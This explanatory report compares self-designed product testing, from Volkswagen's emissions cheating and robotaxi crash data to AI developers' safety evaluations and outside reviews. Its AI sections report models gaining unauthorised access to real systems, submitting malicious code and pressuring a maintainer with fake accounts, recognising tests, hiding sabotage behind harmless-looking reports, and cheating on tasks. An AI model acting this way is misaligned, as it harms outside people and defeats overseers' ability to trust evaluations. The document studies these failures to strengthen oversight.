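Volkswagen cheated on an emissions test that it hadn't designed. US emissions tests are scripted tests, in which a car on rollers in a laboratory follows a published sequence of speeds. Engineers working from 2006 on a diesel engine for the American market realised that they couldn't meet new limits on nitrogen oxides, which are harmful pollutants, with a car that enough people would buy. According to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, they wrote software that recognised the published sequences. The car ran its emission controls fully during a test but reduced them on the road, where it emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount.

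When some cars later developed hardware faults, the engineers suspected that the cars were spending too long in test mode. In 2014 they added a check on the angle of the steering wheel, which helped the software tell rollers from a real road. Volkswagen installed this in existing cars through an update that it presented as an improvement. About 590,000 cars from the 2009 to 2016 model years had cheating software, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

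A small university study exposed the difference. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, paid West Virginia University to measure diesel cars in ordinary driving. The award was about $69,000, according to a presentation by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). The team put portable measuring equipment in three cars and drove them over five routes in California, including motorways, city streets and mountain roads. It also had two of the cars tested in the state regulator's laboratory. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, reported these nitrogen oxide emissions:

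| Car | On the road, compared with the limit | In the laboratory, compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A | 15 to 35 times | About half |
| B | 5 to 20 times | About 40 percent |
| C | At or below it, except about 10 times on the hilly rural route | Not tested |

Cars A and B were Volkswagens, as WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) indicates. Car A emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much on the road as in the laboratory.

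The laboratory results made the road results much harder to explain away. Cars A and B passed the official test easily, so a broken part was evidently not the cause of their high emissions on the road. Steep hills could have raised emissions, and car C, from another manufacturer, also exceeded the limit on hills. But the road tests began with warm engines, which should have lowered emissions.

This still didn't prove that anyone had cheated, and the researchers limited their conclusions to the three cars. Federal and Californian regulators followed up with their own tests and increasingly specific questions. For more than 18 months, Volkswagen employees gave them data and explanations that pointed to innocent technical problems. The road study was therefore not enough without a regulator that had the power and patience to keep asking.

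In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies and agreed to a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty*. The guilty plea makes this case firmer evidence of rigged testing than the settlements with eClinicalWorks, Greenway and NextGen, because those companies did not admit wrongdoing. A separate settlement required Volkswagen to test its cars on the road with the same type of portable equipment that had revealed the cheating. The federal regulator also began screening cars for cheating software one week after it publicly accused Volkswagen.

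### Why disengagement counts compared companies poorly

Companies already test self-driving cars on real roads, so the difficulty is deciding what to count. For years California required companies with a testing permit to report their mileage and their disengagements, the times when the car left self-driving mode. The resulting ratio, miles per disengagement, looks like a measure of safety.

The number depended heavily on each company's instructions to its test drivers. Suppose two companies each drive 100,000 miles with identical software, and in each fleet the software makes ten errors that would cause a crash if the driver didn't take over. Company A tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel unsure, which adds 190 harmless takeovers. Company B tells its drivers to wait until a crash looks likely.

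A: 100,000 ÷ 200 = 500 miles per disengagement

B: 100,000 ÷ 10 = 10,000 miles per disengagement

Company B looks 20 times better, although its software is no better and its testing is probably more dangerous. A company could also raise its figure by driving on easier roads.

Even the definition of a disengagement was open to different readings. *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, in the California Code of Regulations, covered cases in which the technology failed or safe operation required the driver to take over. But the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Final Statement of Reasons* described the reporting duty as covering any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones. A company that followed the narrower reading would have reported fewer disengagements than one that followed the broader one, even if their cars drove equally well.

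The reports also left out cars operating under a deployment permit, which companies need to charge passengers. Waymo, the leading robotaxi company, drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and September 2025, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). All companies together logged only about 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025.

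### California's new reports

On 28 April 2026 California adopted new rules that drop disengagement reports, some of which take effect in stages. California DMV explained that the old reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The industry had opposed expanding them and asked for a different measure. A regulator that drops a report at the industry's request might seem to be giving way, but California replaced it with several others:

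| New report | What companies must count |
|---|---|
| System failures | Malfunctions that stop the system from driving reliably and make a test driver take over |
| Immobilisations | Driverless cars that stop in a traffic lane until a person drives or retrieves them |
| Hard braking, during testing only | Braking above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second that cuts speed by at least 3 metres per second, on roads with limits of 35 mph or more |
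| Crashes | Crashes reportable under federal rules, whatever permit the company holds |
| Mileage | All miles travelled |

Companies have the least room to interpret the braking rule, because instruments in the car can show whether an event counts. The rule on system failures leaves more to the company's judgment. If a car misjudges a cyclist's path while every component is working, the company might argue that there was no malfunction. Immobilisations are easier to verify because other road users see them. The department had previously learned of them only from news reports and social media.

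Companies must also submit a description of their safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe. The California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) says this "preserves the self-certification model" while allowing a robust review. Under the final version, companies explain how their evidence supports the argument but don't have to submit all of the evidence. The department can bring in outside experts and demand information about particular incidents. A car company therefore still designs much of its own evidence, as US health software developers did, but California reviews the substance before granting a permit. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says that makers of ordinary-sized vehicles must also complete 50,000 miles at each stage of testing.

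The power to demand information matters because a company can also be selective in what it discloses about a single crash. In October 2023 a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a robotaxi company backed by General Motors. The car stopped, then dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. California withdrew Cruise's driverless permit after claims that the company had paused its video before the dragging began.

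### Waymo's crash studies

Crashes are a better measure than disengagements because they are much closer to the harm that regulators want to prevent, and because other people often record them. Since 2021 a federal order has required companies to report crashes of self-driving cars. Waymo's researchers have compared its driverless crashes with those of human drivers, and other studies have used insurance claims. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarise the results:

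| Outcome | Waymo miles | Reduction compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crashes | 7.1 million | 55% |
| Crashes with any reported injury | 7.1 million | 80% |
| Property-damage claims | 25.3 million | 88%, or 86% against the newest cars |
| Bodily-injury claims | 25.3 million | 92%, or 90% against the newest cars |

The comparison with the newest cars addresses the objection that Waymo's vehicles might do well simply because they are modern. In 2025 Kusano and colleagues at Waymo extended the crash comparison to 56.7 million miles and 11 groups of crash types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

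These results are much more informative than miles per disengagement, but they still depend on choices about the human benchmark. People don't report every minor crash to the police, while Waymo must report its crashes under the federal order. If police record 20 crashes by human drivers over a given distance, and Waymo has 12 that meet the same definition over the same distance, the reduction is 40 percent. But if police hear about only two-thirds of the human drivers' crashes, the true human figure is 30 and the reduction is 60 percent. Correcting for missing reports is legitimate, but it can add 20 percentage points to the company's result, so outsiders need to be able to check it. The study of 7.1 million miles also corrected for the type of vehicle and road.

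Another weak point is that Waymo supplies the mileage used to calculate its crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* avoids this problem by comparing the mix of crash types instead of their rates. Suppose 30 of 100 crashes by human drivers happen at intersections, but only 3 of 45 crashes by driverless cars do. The share of intersection crashes is then 30 percent for human drivers and about 7 percent for driverless cars. An outsider can calculate these shares from crash reports alone. The study found a pattern consistent with Waymo's results for intersection crashes and single-vehicle crashes. But the method can't show that driverless cars crash less often overall, because the shares would stay the same if every type of crash doubled.

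The human drivers used as a benchmark also need to drive on similar roads. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* describes another study, by Chen and Shladover, that compared driverless Waymo and Cruise cars with Uber drivers in San Francisco, a closer match than a national average. Conditions can change when a company expands, so a good record in a few sunny cities may not carry over to one with snow.

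Deaths are too rare for firm conclusions yet. Waymo's cars had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by December 2025. Even if they had caused no deaths at all, the upper bound on their rate would be:

3 ÷ 170.7 million ≈ 1.8 deaths per 100 million miles

Waymo's record provides strong evidence about injuries and ordinary crashes but much less about fatal ones, because US traffic averages only a little over one death per 100 million miles.

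### What made some of these tests informative

Who wrote the test mattered less than one might expect. The FDA learns a lot from trials that drug companies design themselves, whereas for years the government learned almost nothing from its own emissions test about how Volkswagen's diesels behaved on the road.

| Evidence | Who fixed the outcome, and when | Compared with | Could the maker avoid showing bad results? |
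|---|---|---|---|
| Drug trials filed with the FDA | The company, before the trial | Usually a placebo group | Hardly |
| The same trials in journals | The company, sometimes after seeing results | Usually a placebo group | Yes, often |
| Official diesel emissions test | The government, in a published script | A legal limit | Yes, by recognising the test |
| Disengagement counts | The state, but drivers' instructions affected the count | Nothing reliable | Partly |
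| Waymo's crash studies | Mostly federal rules, police and insurers | Human drivers | With difficulty |

Two of these cases come close to controlled comparisons. The same antidepressant trials looked much more favorable in journals than in the FDA's full files, because companies could leave out failures and change outcomes when they published. Having someone else review the complete results clearly made a difference. In the West Virginia study, the same two Volkswagens passed in the laboratory and failed on the road, where the software no longer detected a test. That is equally clear evidence for measuring a product under conditions its maker can't predict.

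The case for a good benchmark is less direct, because disengagements and crashes differ in several ways. But numbers are hard to interpret without some comparison. Waymo's crash count would mean little without a human crash rate, and a placebo group lets researchers separate a drug's effect from ordinary recovery.

Most US real-world test plans for health software had no such benchmark and left developers to define success. Better controls could have made the plans far more informative about interoperability. To learn about safety, ONC would also have needed data on a different outcome, such as wrong doses or missed allergies, just as California now collects data on crashes.

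## How do AI developers test their own models, and what have the results shown?

AI developers choose most of the tests of their own models, as health software vendors did in their real-world test plans. An AI evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, which the developer uses as evidence about the model's risks. For example, an evaluation may test whether a model can break into a simulated company network. Most evaluations use simulated settings, so they resemble laboratory tests more than field tests. But many of them address safety directly, which the US interoperability tests never did.

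### Who chooses the tests under current rules

The EU, California and New York all regulate the most capable general-purpose AI models, but they largely let developers choose which tests to run.

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers can show compliance by following a code of practice published in July 2025. A company that signs the code's safety chapter chooses evaluations suited to the risks it has identified and sends a report to the EU's AI Office before putting the model on the market. It must also normally involve independent evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or the company can't find anyone qualified.

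California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework describing how they assess catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must summarise their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part, though they may redact trade secrets. The law sets no pass mark, but a developer that makes a false statement about catastrophic risk can face a penalty of up to $1 million. California began requiring these accounts of AI testing in the same year that ONC dropped its model cards for predictive tools in health records.

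New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and then amended to resemble California's law more closely, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in most cases in California.

A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't tell who designs its tests.

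| Regime | Who designs and runs the tests | Who judges the results | Who sees them |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 60 | The developer, under a plan that a national authority can refuse | The developer, which reports the outcome to the authority | Mainly the authorities |
| EU code of practice | The developer, normally with outside evaluators | The developer, though the AI Office can challenge it | The AI Office; the public may get a summary |
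| California's SB 53 | The developer | The developer, under its own published framework | Anyone, in summary and with redactions |
| New York's RAISE Act | The developer | Largely as in California | Largely as in California |
| US voluntary framework | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

SB 53 improves on the US health software scheme in one respect by making it illegal for a developer to depart from its own framework. But a developer can comply by writing an undemanding framework and following it.

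### Article 60 plans compared with health software plans

The EU has a scheme with the same name as the American one. Article 60 of the EU AI Act lets a developer test a high-risk AI system on real people before selling it, if the developer first writes a "real-world testing plan". High-risk systems include software that ranks job applicants or assesses whether someone should get a loan. The Act's general provisions, including this one, started to apply on 2 August 2026.

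The plan must describe the test's objectives and method, the places, population and period it covers, and how the developer will run and monitor it. The Commission is supposed to specify the details. These requirements are about as general as ONC's, so the schemes differ mostly in what happens after the developer writes the plan.

| Item | US health software plan | Article 60 plan |
|---|---|---|
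| Purpose | A yearly duty for keeping a certificate | Permission to test before sale |
| Method and measures | The developer chooses | The developer proposes |
| Approval | A certification body checked that the plan was complete | A national authority approves or refuses the plan and the test |
| If the reviewer doesn't respond | The developer still had to file on time | Approval after 30 days, unless national law rules this out |
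| Length | The developer chose, within the test year | Six months at most, with one possible extension of six months |
| Pass mark | Not required | Not mentioned in the article |
| People affected | The plan did not have to address consent | They must normally give informed consent |
| Public access | Anyone could read the plan and the results | The registered details stay with the authorities unless the developer agrees to publish them |

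The national authority's power to refuse a test plan could make a large difference. Suppose a company plans to test its hiring software at three technology firms with young applicants. The authority could refuse the plan until the company added an employer with older applicants or named an error rate that would count as failure.

An authority short of staff may not use this power much, though. If it doesn't respond within 30 days, the developer can usually treat the test plan as approved. The authority may also focus mainly on protecting the people in the test, and a test can be safe for them without being informative.

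Consent also protects people, but it can bias the sample. Article 61 of the EU AI Act requires developers to tell participants about the test's nature and objectives and any inconvenience it may cause them. Applicants who agree to let software rank them may differ from those who refuse, just as clinics that volunteered to help a software vendor probably differed from its other customers.

The main disadvantage is that the public can't normally see the information listed in the EU AI Act's *Annex IX*, which developers must register and keep up to date. Researchers found the gaps in US vendors' reports because those reports were public, and they couldn't easily look for similar gaps in Article 60 tests.

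Amendments have extended Article 60 of the EU AI Act to AI in some products that fall under other EU safety laws. Article 60a, inserted by Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, lets member states allow similar tests for a further group of products, including cars and aircraft. Hardly any record exists yet of how authorities use their power of approval. The test plans cover AI systems built for particular purposes, so they provide little evidence of how developers test general-purpose models.

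### Private tests on a public leaderboard

The best-documented case of developers choosing among results involves Chatbot Arena, a public website that measures how much people like a model's answers rather than how safe the model is. A user types a question, gets answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site converts millions of votes into a ranking, which companies quote in their marketing.

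In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh and colleagues examined about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They also collected contests themselves and asked the unnamed models who had made them. They found that some companies tested many versions privately and published a score only for the one they chose. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing its Llama 4 models.

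Even identical models can get different scores, because different users ask different questions. When the researchers submitted two copies of the same model under different names, the scores came out 17 points apart. Picking the best of many such scores therefore rewards luck. Suppose a company submits 27 equally good versions, and chance moves each score up or down with a standard deviation of 10 points. The best of 27 draws from a normal distribution is on average about two standard deviations above the mean:

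2.0 × 10 = 20 points

The company gains about 20 points without improving anything. New votes on the released model should gradually remove this advantage, but the company will already have used the higher score in its launch publicity. In practice the versions differ, so some of the gain is real. Trying 27 designs and releasing the best one is useful to customers, and readers only need to know that the company tried 27.

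The researchers found that OpenAI and Google also had an advantage in data. They estimated that each company had received about a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 models with openly available weights had together received about 30 percent. Training on this data is legal, but it is a mild form of tailoring a product to a known test. In an experiment, the researchers trained a model on different mixtures of data and tested it on questions resembling the site's. Its win rate rose from 23.5 percent with no data from the site to 49.9 percent when such data made up 70 percent of the mixture.

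Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard. The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis but did not deny that companies could test several versions privately. A developer could likewise run a safety evaluation on several versions of a model, or ask the questions in several ways, and report the most reassuring result. The study doesn't show that any developer has done this.

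### What safety reports leave out

Some developers publish very little about their safety tests. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group concerned with AI risk, reviewed seven leading companies for its *AI Safety Index* in summer 2025. It found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported substantial testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

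The weaknesses of Anthropic's reports are better known than those of other developers' reports, partly because Anthropic lets outsiders review them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of the company's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Its evidence included a survey of its own staff about how they used the model.

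METR's review (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative one. Its argument also left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely.

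Even so, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence from outside the report, including its own tests of the model and the lack of any public reports that the model had automated a key field of research. METR would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone, which did not establish the developer's conclusion. Anthropic was expected to revise the public version of the report after the review.

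The next report, in August 2026, disclosed more about some problems. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the 186-page document, points out that the company's best task-based tests of automated research had become saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish between them. A low score can reassure a developer that its model lacks a dangerous skill. Once the model completes nearly every task, the developer has to rely on other evidence, such as staff opinions or internal measurements of research progress, which outsiders can't easily repeat.

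Anthropic also acknowledged limits on its behavioural tests. The contents list of its *Risk Report* (2026) includes the possibility that evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested) is more common than the company believes. In one section, Claude, Anthropic's own model, reviews the assessment of the risk from Claude models. This review may catch mistakes in the argument, but it isn't independent.

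Anthropic's trust, a governance body that can request an outside review of the company's risk report, had not requested one when the report appeared, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR later reviewed two sections. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) described a fairly light review based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to redact any part, but did neither. The reviewers made only minor changes after its feedback and altered no conclusions. But if Anthropic had vetoed an unfavourable review, the public might never have heard of it, so readers can't judge from published reviews how favourable such reviews usually are.

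### The dispute over Anthropic's research speed

The second review concerned a single number. If AI models help a company build better AI models, progress could become too fast for anyone to assess the risks, so Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for such acceleration. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company reaches this threshold when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and can plausibly attribute the increase to AI. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

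In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. The private version was less definite, as Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speedup factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report.

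Describing 1.97 as less than two is strictly correct, but a reader of the public version could reasonably have imagined 1.3 or 1.5. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

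METR also made its own assessment of the acceleration, using internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from 12 August. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied benchmark scores, computing use and staff numbers. METR took no payment except free use of Anthropic's models, which it used mostly to analyse the data.

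The main public evidence is a composite of many benchmark scores. METR compared its growth since October 2025 with the earlier rate:

| Estimate | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times |
| 95 percent confidence interval for that analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range with other analytical choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
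| METR's overall judgment, using other evidence too | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The uncertainty is far larger than the gap between 1.97 and 2. It weakens any claim to know which side of the threshold Anthropic was on, including both Anthropic's public statement and the view that it had crossed. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October, also with a lot of uncertainty.

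Outsiders can check only part of this reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose only that the company had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR also worked from records and interviews and did not try the unreleased models itself.

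Anthropic said it had removed confidential information that could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to an Associated Press report cited by Brinsa. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, regretted the redactions but thought they were worth accepting to get the report.

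The company's argument has some merit, because faster progress at competing companies could add to the risk METR was assessing. But the argument applies only to publication, and a regulator could read the same evidence in confidence. The FDA sees complete trial results and can refuse a drug, whereas METR saw a great deal but could not demand more or stop anything. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on observations of current models.

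The discrepancy between the two versions of the August report came to light only because Anthropic had let METR read the private version. No health software vendor in the US scheme seems to have given an outsider similar access to its internal figures. The episode is evidence that a developer's summary can leave out an important qualification, but also that Anthropic was unusually willing to let someone find out. Companies that publish less may have larger omissions that nobody has had the chance to notice.

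### Faults that developers disclosed themselves

Developers have also reported serious faults that their own checks uncovered. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the coverage of a classifier that screens for dangerous chemical and biological requests. It revised its past assessment of that risk. Outsiders would have been unlikely to find out about the gap if the company had kept quiet.

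In a more serious case, Anthropic reported on 30 July 2026 that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains how the company found them. It first scanned about 141,000 transcripts, using an AI agent to search them quickly, and this search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Staff found those in August while they were collecting transcripts to share with METR, and the set contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched far more widely:

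481 million transcripts → 9.2 million flagged for signs of internet access → the same four incidents

9.2 ÷ 481 ≈ 1.9%

The first stage looked for signs such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 1.9 percent of records it flagged. The search found no other case of similar or worse severity, though Claude would not have read a transcript without those signs. Still, a search of 481 million records is far more thorough than anything in the health software reports, and Anthropic notified everyone affected. Anthropic looked again because an outside reviewer had requested data, which shows that a reviewer can help without finding a fault itself.

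The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests models from several companies, had a similar incident. In July 2026 it gave Claude Mythos 5 a task that involved retrieving a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. AISI (2026) reported that, in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, but no harm resulted.

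Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) puts the number of runs with unsanctioned actions at 9 out of 43, or 21 percent. A smaller test could easily have missed this. If each run independently had a 21 percent chance of going wrong, the chance of seeing nothing wrong in five runs would be:

(34 ÷ 43)^5 ≈ 31%

A developer that ran the task five times would have had almost a one in three chance of missing the problem and reporting a clean result. With 43 runs, that chance would have been tiny.

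### Models that suspect a test

AI models can often recognise an evaluation without being programmed to, unlike Volkswagen's software, which engineers wrote to recognise an emissions test. The usual evidence is the reasoning text that a model produces before it acts, which may include a remark that the situation looks artificial.

In some tests, models now very often suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends. OpenAI also reports that its newer models often recognise tests, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Inconsistent data or unrealistic replies from simulated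 tools can reveal that a model is being tested.

The figure of 96 percent doesn't mean that the model was sure about the test, or that it behaved differently because of it. But it makes good results much harder to interpret. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20 percent of cases when it doesn't suspect a test and never does when it does. If it suspects a test in 96 percent of evaluation runs but only 5 percent of the time in ordinary use, its rates of misbehaviour are:

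In the evaluation: 4% × 20% = 0.8%

In ordinary use: 95% × 20% = 19%

The evaluation would understate the problem more than twentyfold, even if the developer ran it honestly thousands of times. A larger sample can't correct this, because the error doesn't come from sampling. If suspicion has no effect on behaviour, both rates are the same and the test is fine. Nobody can tell from the evaluation score alone which is true.

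Suspecting that a situation is simulated can also make a model behave worse. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that in the July incident, Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated. This could mean that the model would have left them alone if it had known they were real, and that the test therefore overstated the danger.

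The researchers checked this by recreating the situation in a simulation. The model had invalid reasons for thinking the targets were simulated. When the researchers told it that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, it attacked about as often. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies and advised evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model writes that everything is simulated. That seems right, since a model that mistakes a real person for a simulated one is dangerous whatever the reason.

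Newer Claude models attacked less often in the recreated scenario, but they also wrote more often that they were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. The attack rates fit both explanations, which have very different implications for ordinary use.

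Reading a model's reasoning helps less if the reasoning doesn't match what the model tells its users. AISI tested whether models would continue sabotaging AI safety research when given a conversation in which the sabotage had already begun. In the cases where Claude Mythos Preview continued, it reasoned about the sabotage but presented its work as harmless 65 percent of the time, compared with 5 to 8 percent for two earlier Claude models. AISI doesn't know why the rate was so much higher. Because the experiment supplied the earlier sabotage, the figures don't show how often any model would start it unprompted.

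Models also sometimes cheat in tests of skill. AISI gave five models cybersecurity tasks with clear rules and an intended route to the solution, and each model tried shortcuts or prohibited actions in some runs. The Decoder lists rates from 7.8 percent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (67 of 475). A tester who checks only whether the model found the answer would count a successful shortcut as skill. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and thinks the details of the model's training matter more.

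Evaluators can make their tests harder to recognise. AISI built a simulation of a coding assistant working inside an AI company, based on a testing tool released by Anthropic. Models considered the possibility of a test much less often in this simulation than with the original tool. But the December figure suggests that newer models can recognise even improved tests, although AISI may not have used the same scenarios.

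Besides running fixed tests, OpenAI monitors its models during training and internal use, and uses AI agents to look for misbehaviour. Records of real work avoid much of the problem of models behaving differently when they detect a test, because real work contains fewer signs of one. They can also include rare situations that no tester would have thought of. But the developer holds those records and decides what counts as misbehaviour, as athenahealth decided which server errors counted as successes.

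## Which safeguards would make AI developers' own tests informative?

Like a vendor of health records software, an AI developer knows its product's weak points better than outsiders do, profits from a reassuring result, and mostly chooses its own measures. Those conditions led to weak tests of records software even without cheating, and none of them depends on what the software does. AI developers with the same freedom would probably behave similarly.

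The comparison is also limited because health data has settled standards, while tests of AI models are much less mature. ONC could have written precise measures, such as whether a prescription carries the right RxNorm code. For AI models, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of how test conditions affect measured safety, found that the choice of scoring method could create an apparent safety finding or reverse it. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that METR first estimated that the model GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours when METR stopped counting the runs in which the model had exploited a shortcut.

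A regulator that required detailed test methods today might therefore require bad ones. ONC's argument for letting developers choose their methods is stronger for AI than it was for health records software, but it is still a weak argument against requiring minimum sample sizes.

Faults in records software are often common enough to show up in a few thousand messages, but the AI harms that worry regulators most are rare and severe. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how much a clean result on a 520-prompt test, the size of a widely used set of harmful requests, should change a reader's mind. The calculation compares two possibilities, that a model's rate of harmful answers is at a given level or that it is only half that.

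| Rates compared | Shift in the odds towards the lower rate after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 or 1 in 200 | 14 times |
| 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000 | 1.3 times |
| 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 200,000 | 1.003 times |

A clean result is strong evidence of safety when the harm is common but almost no evidence when the harm is very rare, and a set of prompts large enough to help with the rarest harms would be impractical. Kaur points to a better approach, using attacks that work much more often on a dangerous model than on a safe one. If an attack succeeds 90 percent of the time against a dangerous model and 10 percent of the time against a safe one, a single failed attack shifts the odds ninefold in favor of the model being safe. At the rates in the table's second row, the same shift would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts. Developers are often in the best position to design such attacks, because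 they know where their models are weak.

ONC's timetable could leave two and a half years between certification and published results, but AI developers release new versions every few months and adjust them between releases. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks.

### The experiment on pollution auditors in Gujarat

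Having an outsider check a developer's test can improve it, but outsiders have their own incentives. The best evidence on how to manage those incentives comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, a court order has required heavily polluting plants to file a yearly audit of their emissions. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. On paper, the safeguards were strict. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could disqualify auditors who filed false reports.

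In practice, plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that cost roughly 40,000 to do properly at a typical textile factory, so many auditors were evidently skipping measurements. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took 473 plants and randomly chose about half of them for four changes:

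- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges repeated 20 percent of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat ones. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

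The researchers also had the colleges repeat some readings at plants under the old system, and the results were far from what the auditors had reported. For particulates (soot and dust), auditors reported 7 percent of plants above the legal limit, while the repeat readings put 59 percent above it. Auditors placed 73 percent of plants just under the limit, between 75 and 100 percent of it, but the repeat readings placed only 19 percent in that range.

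The changes cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rules. This suggests that the incentives mattered more than the honesty of particular firms.

Plants under the new system also polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which the regulator was most likely to shut down or cut off from electricity. The share of readings within the limits barely rose. So accurate reports seem to have changed behaviour mainly where plants expected the regulator to act on them.

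Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes together, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers didn't randomise its timing. They tentatively estimate costs of about $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300. The experiment lasted two years, and over a longer period the colleges might have started colluding with the auditors.

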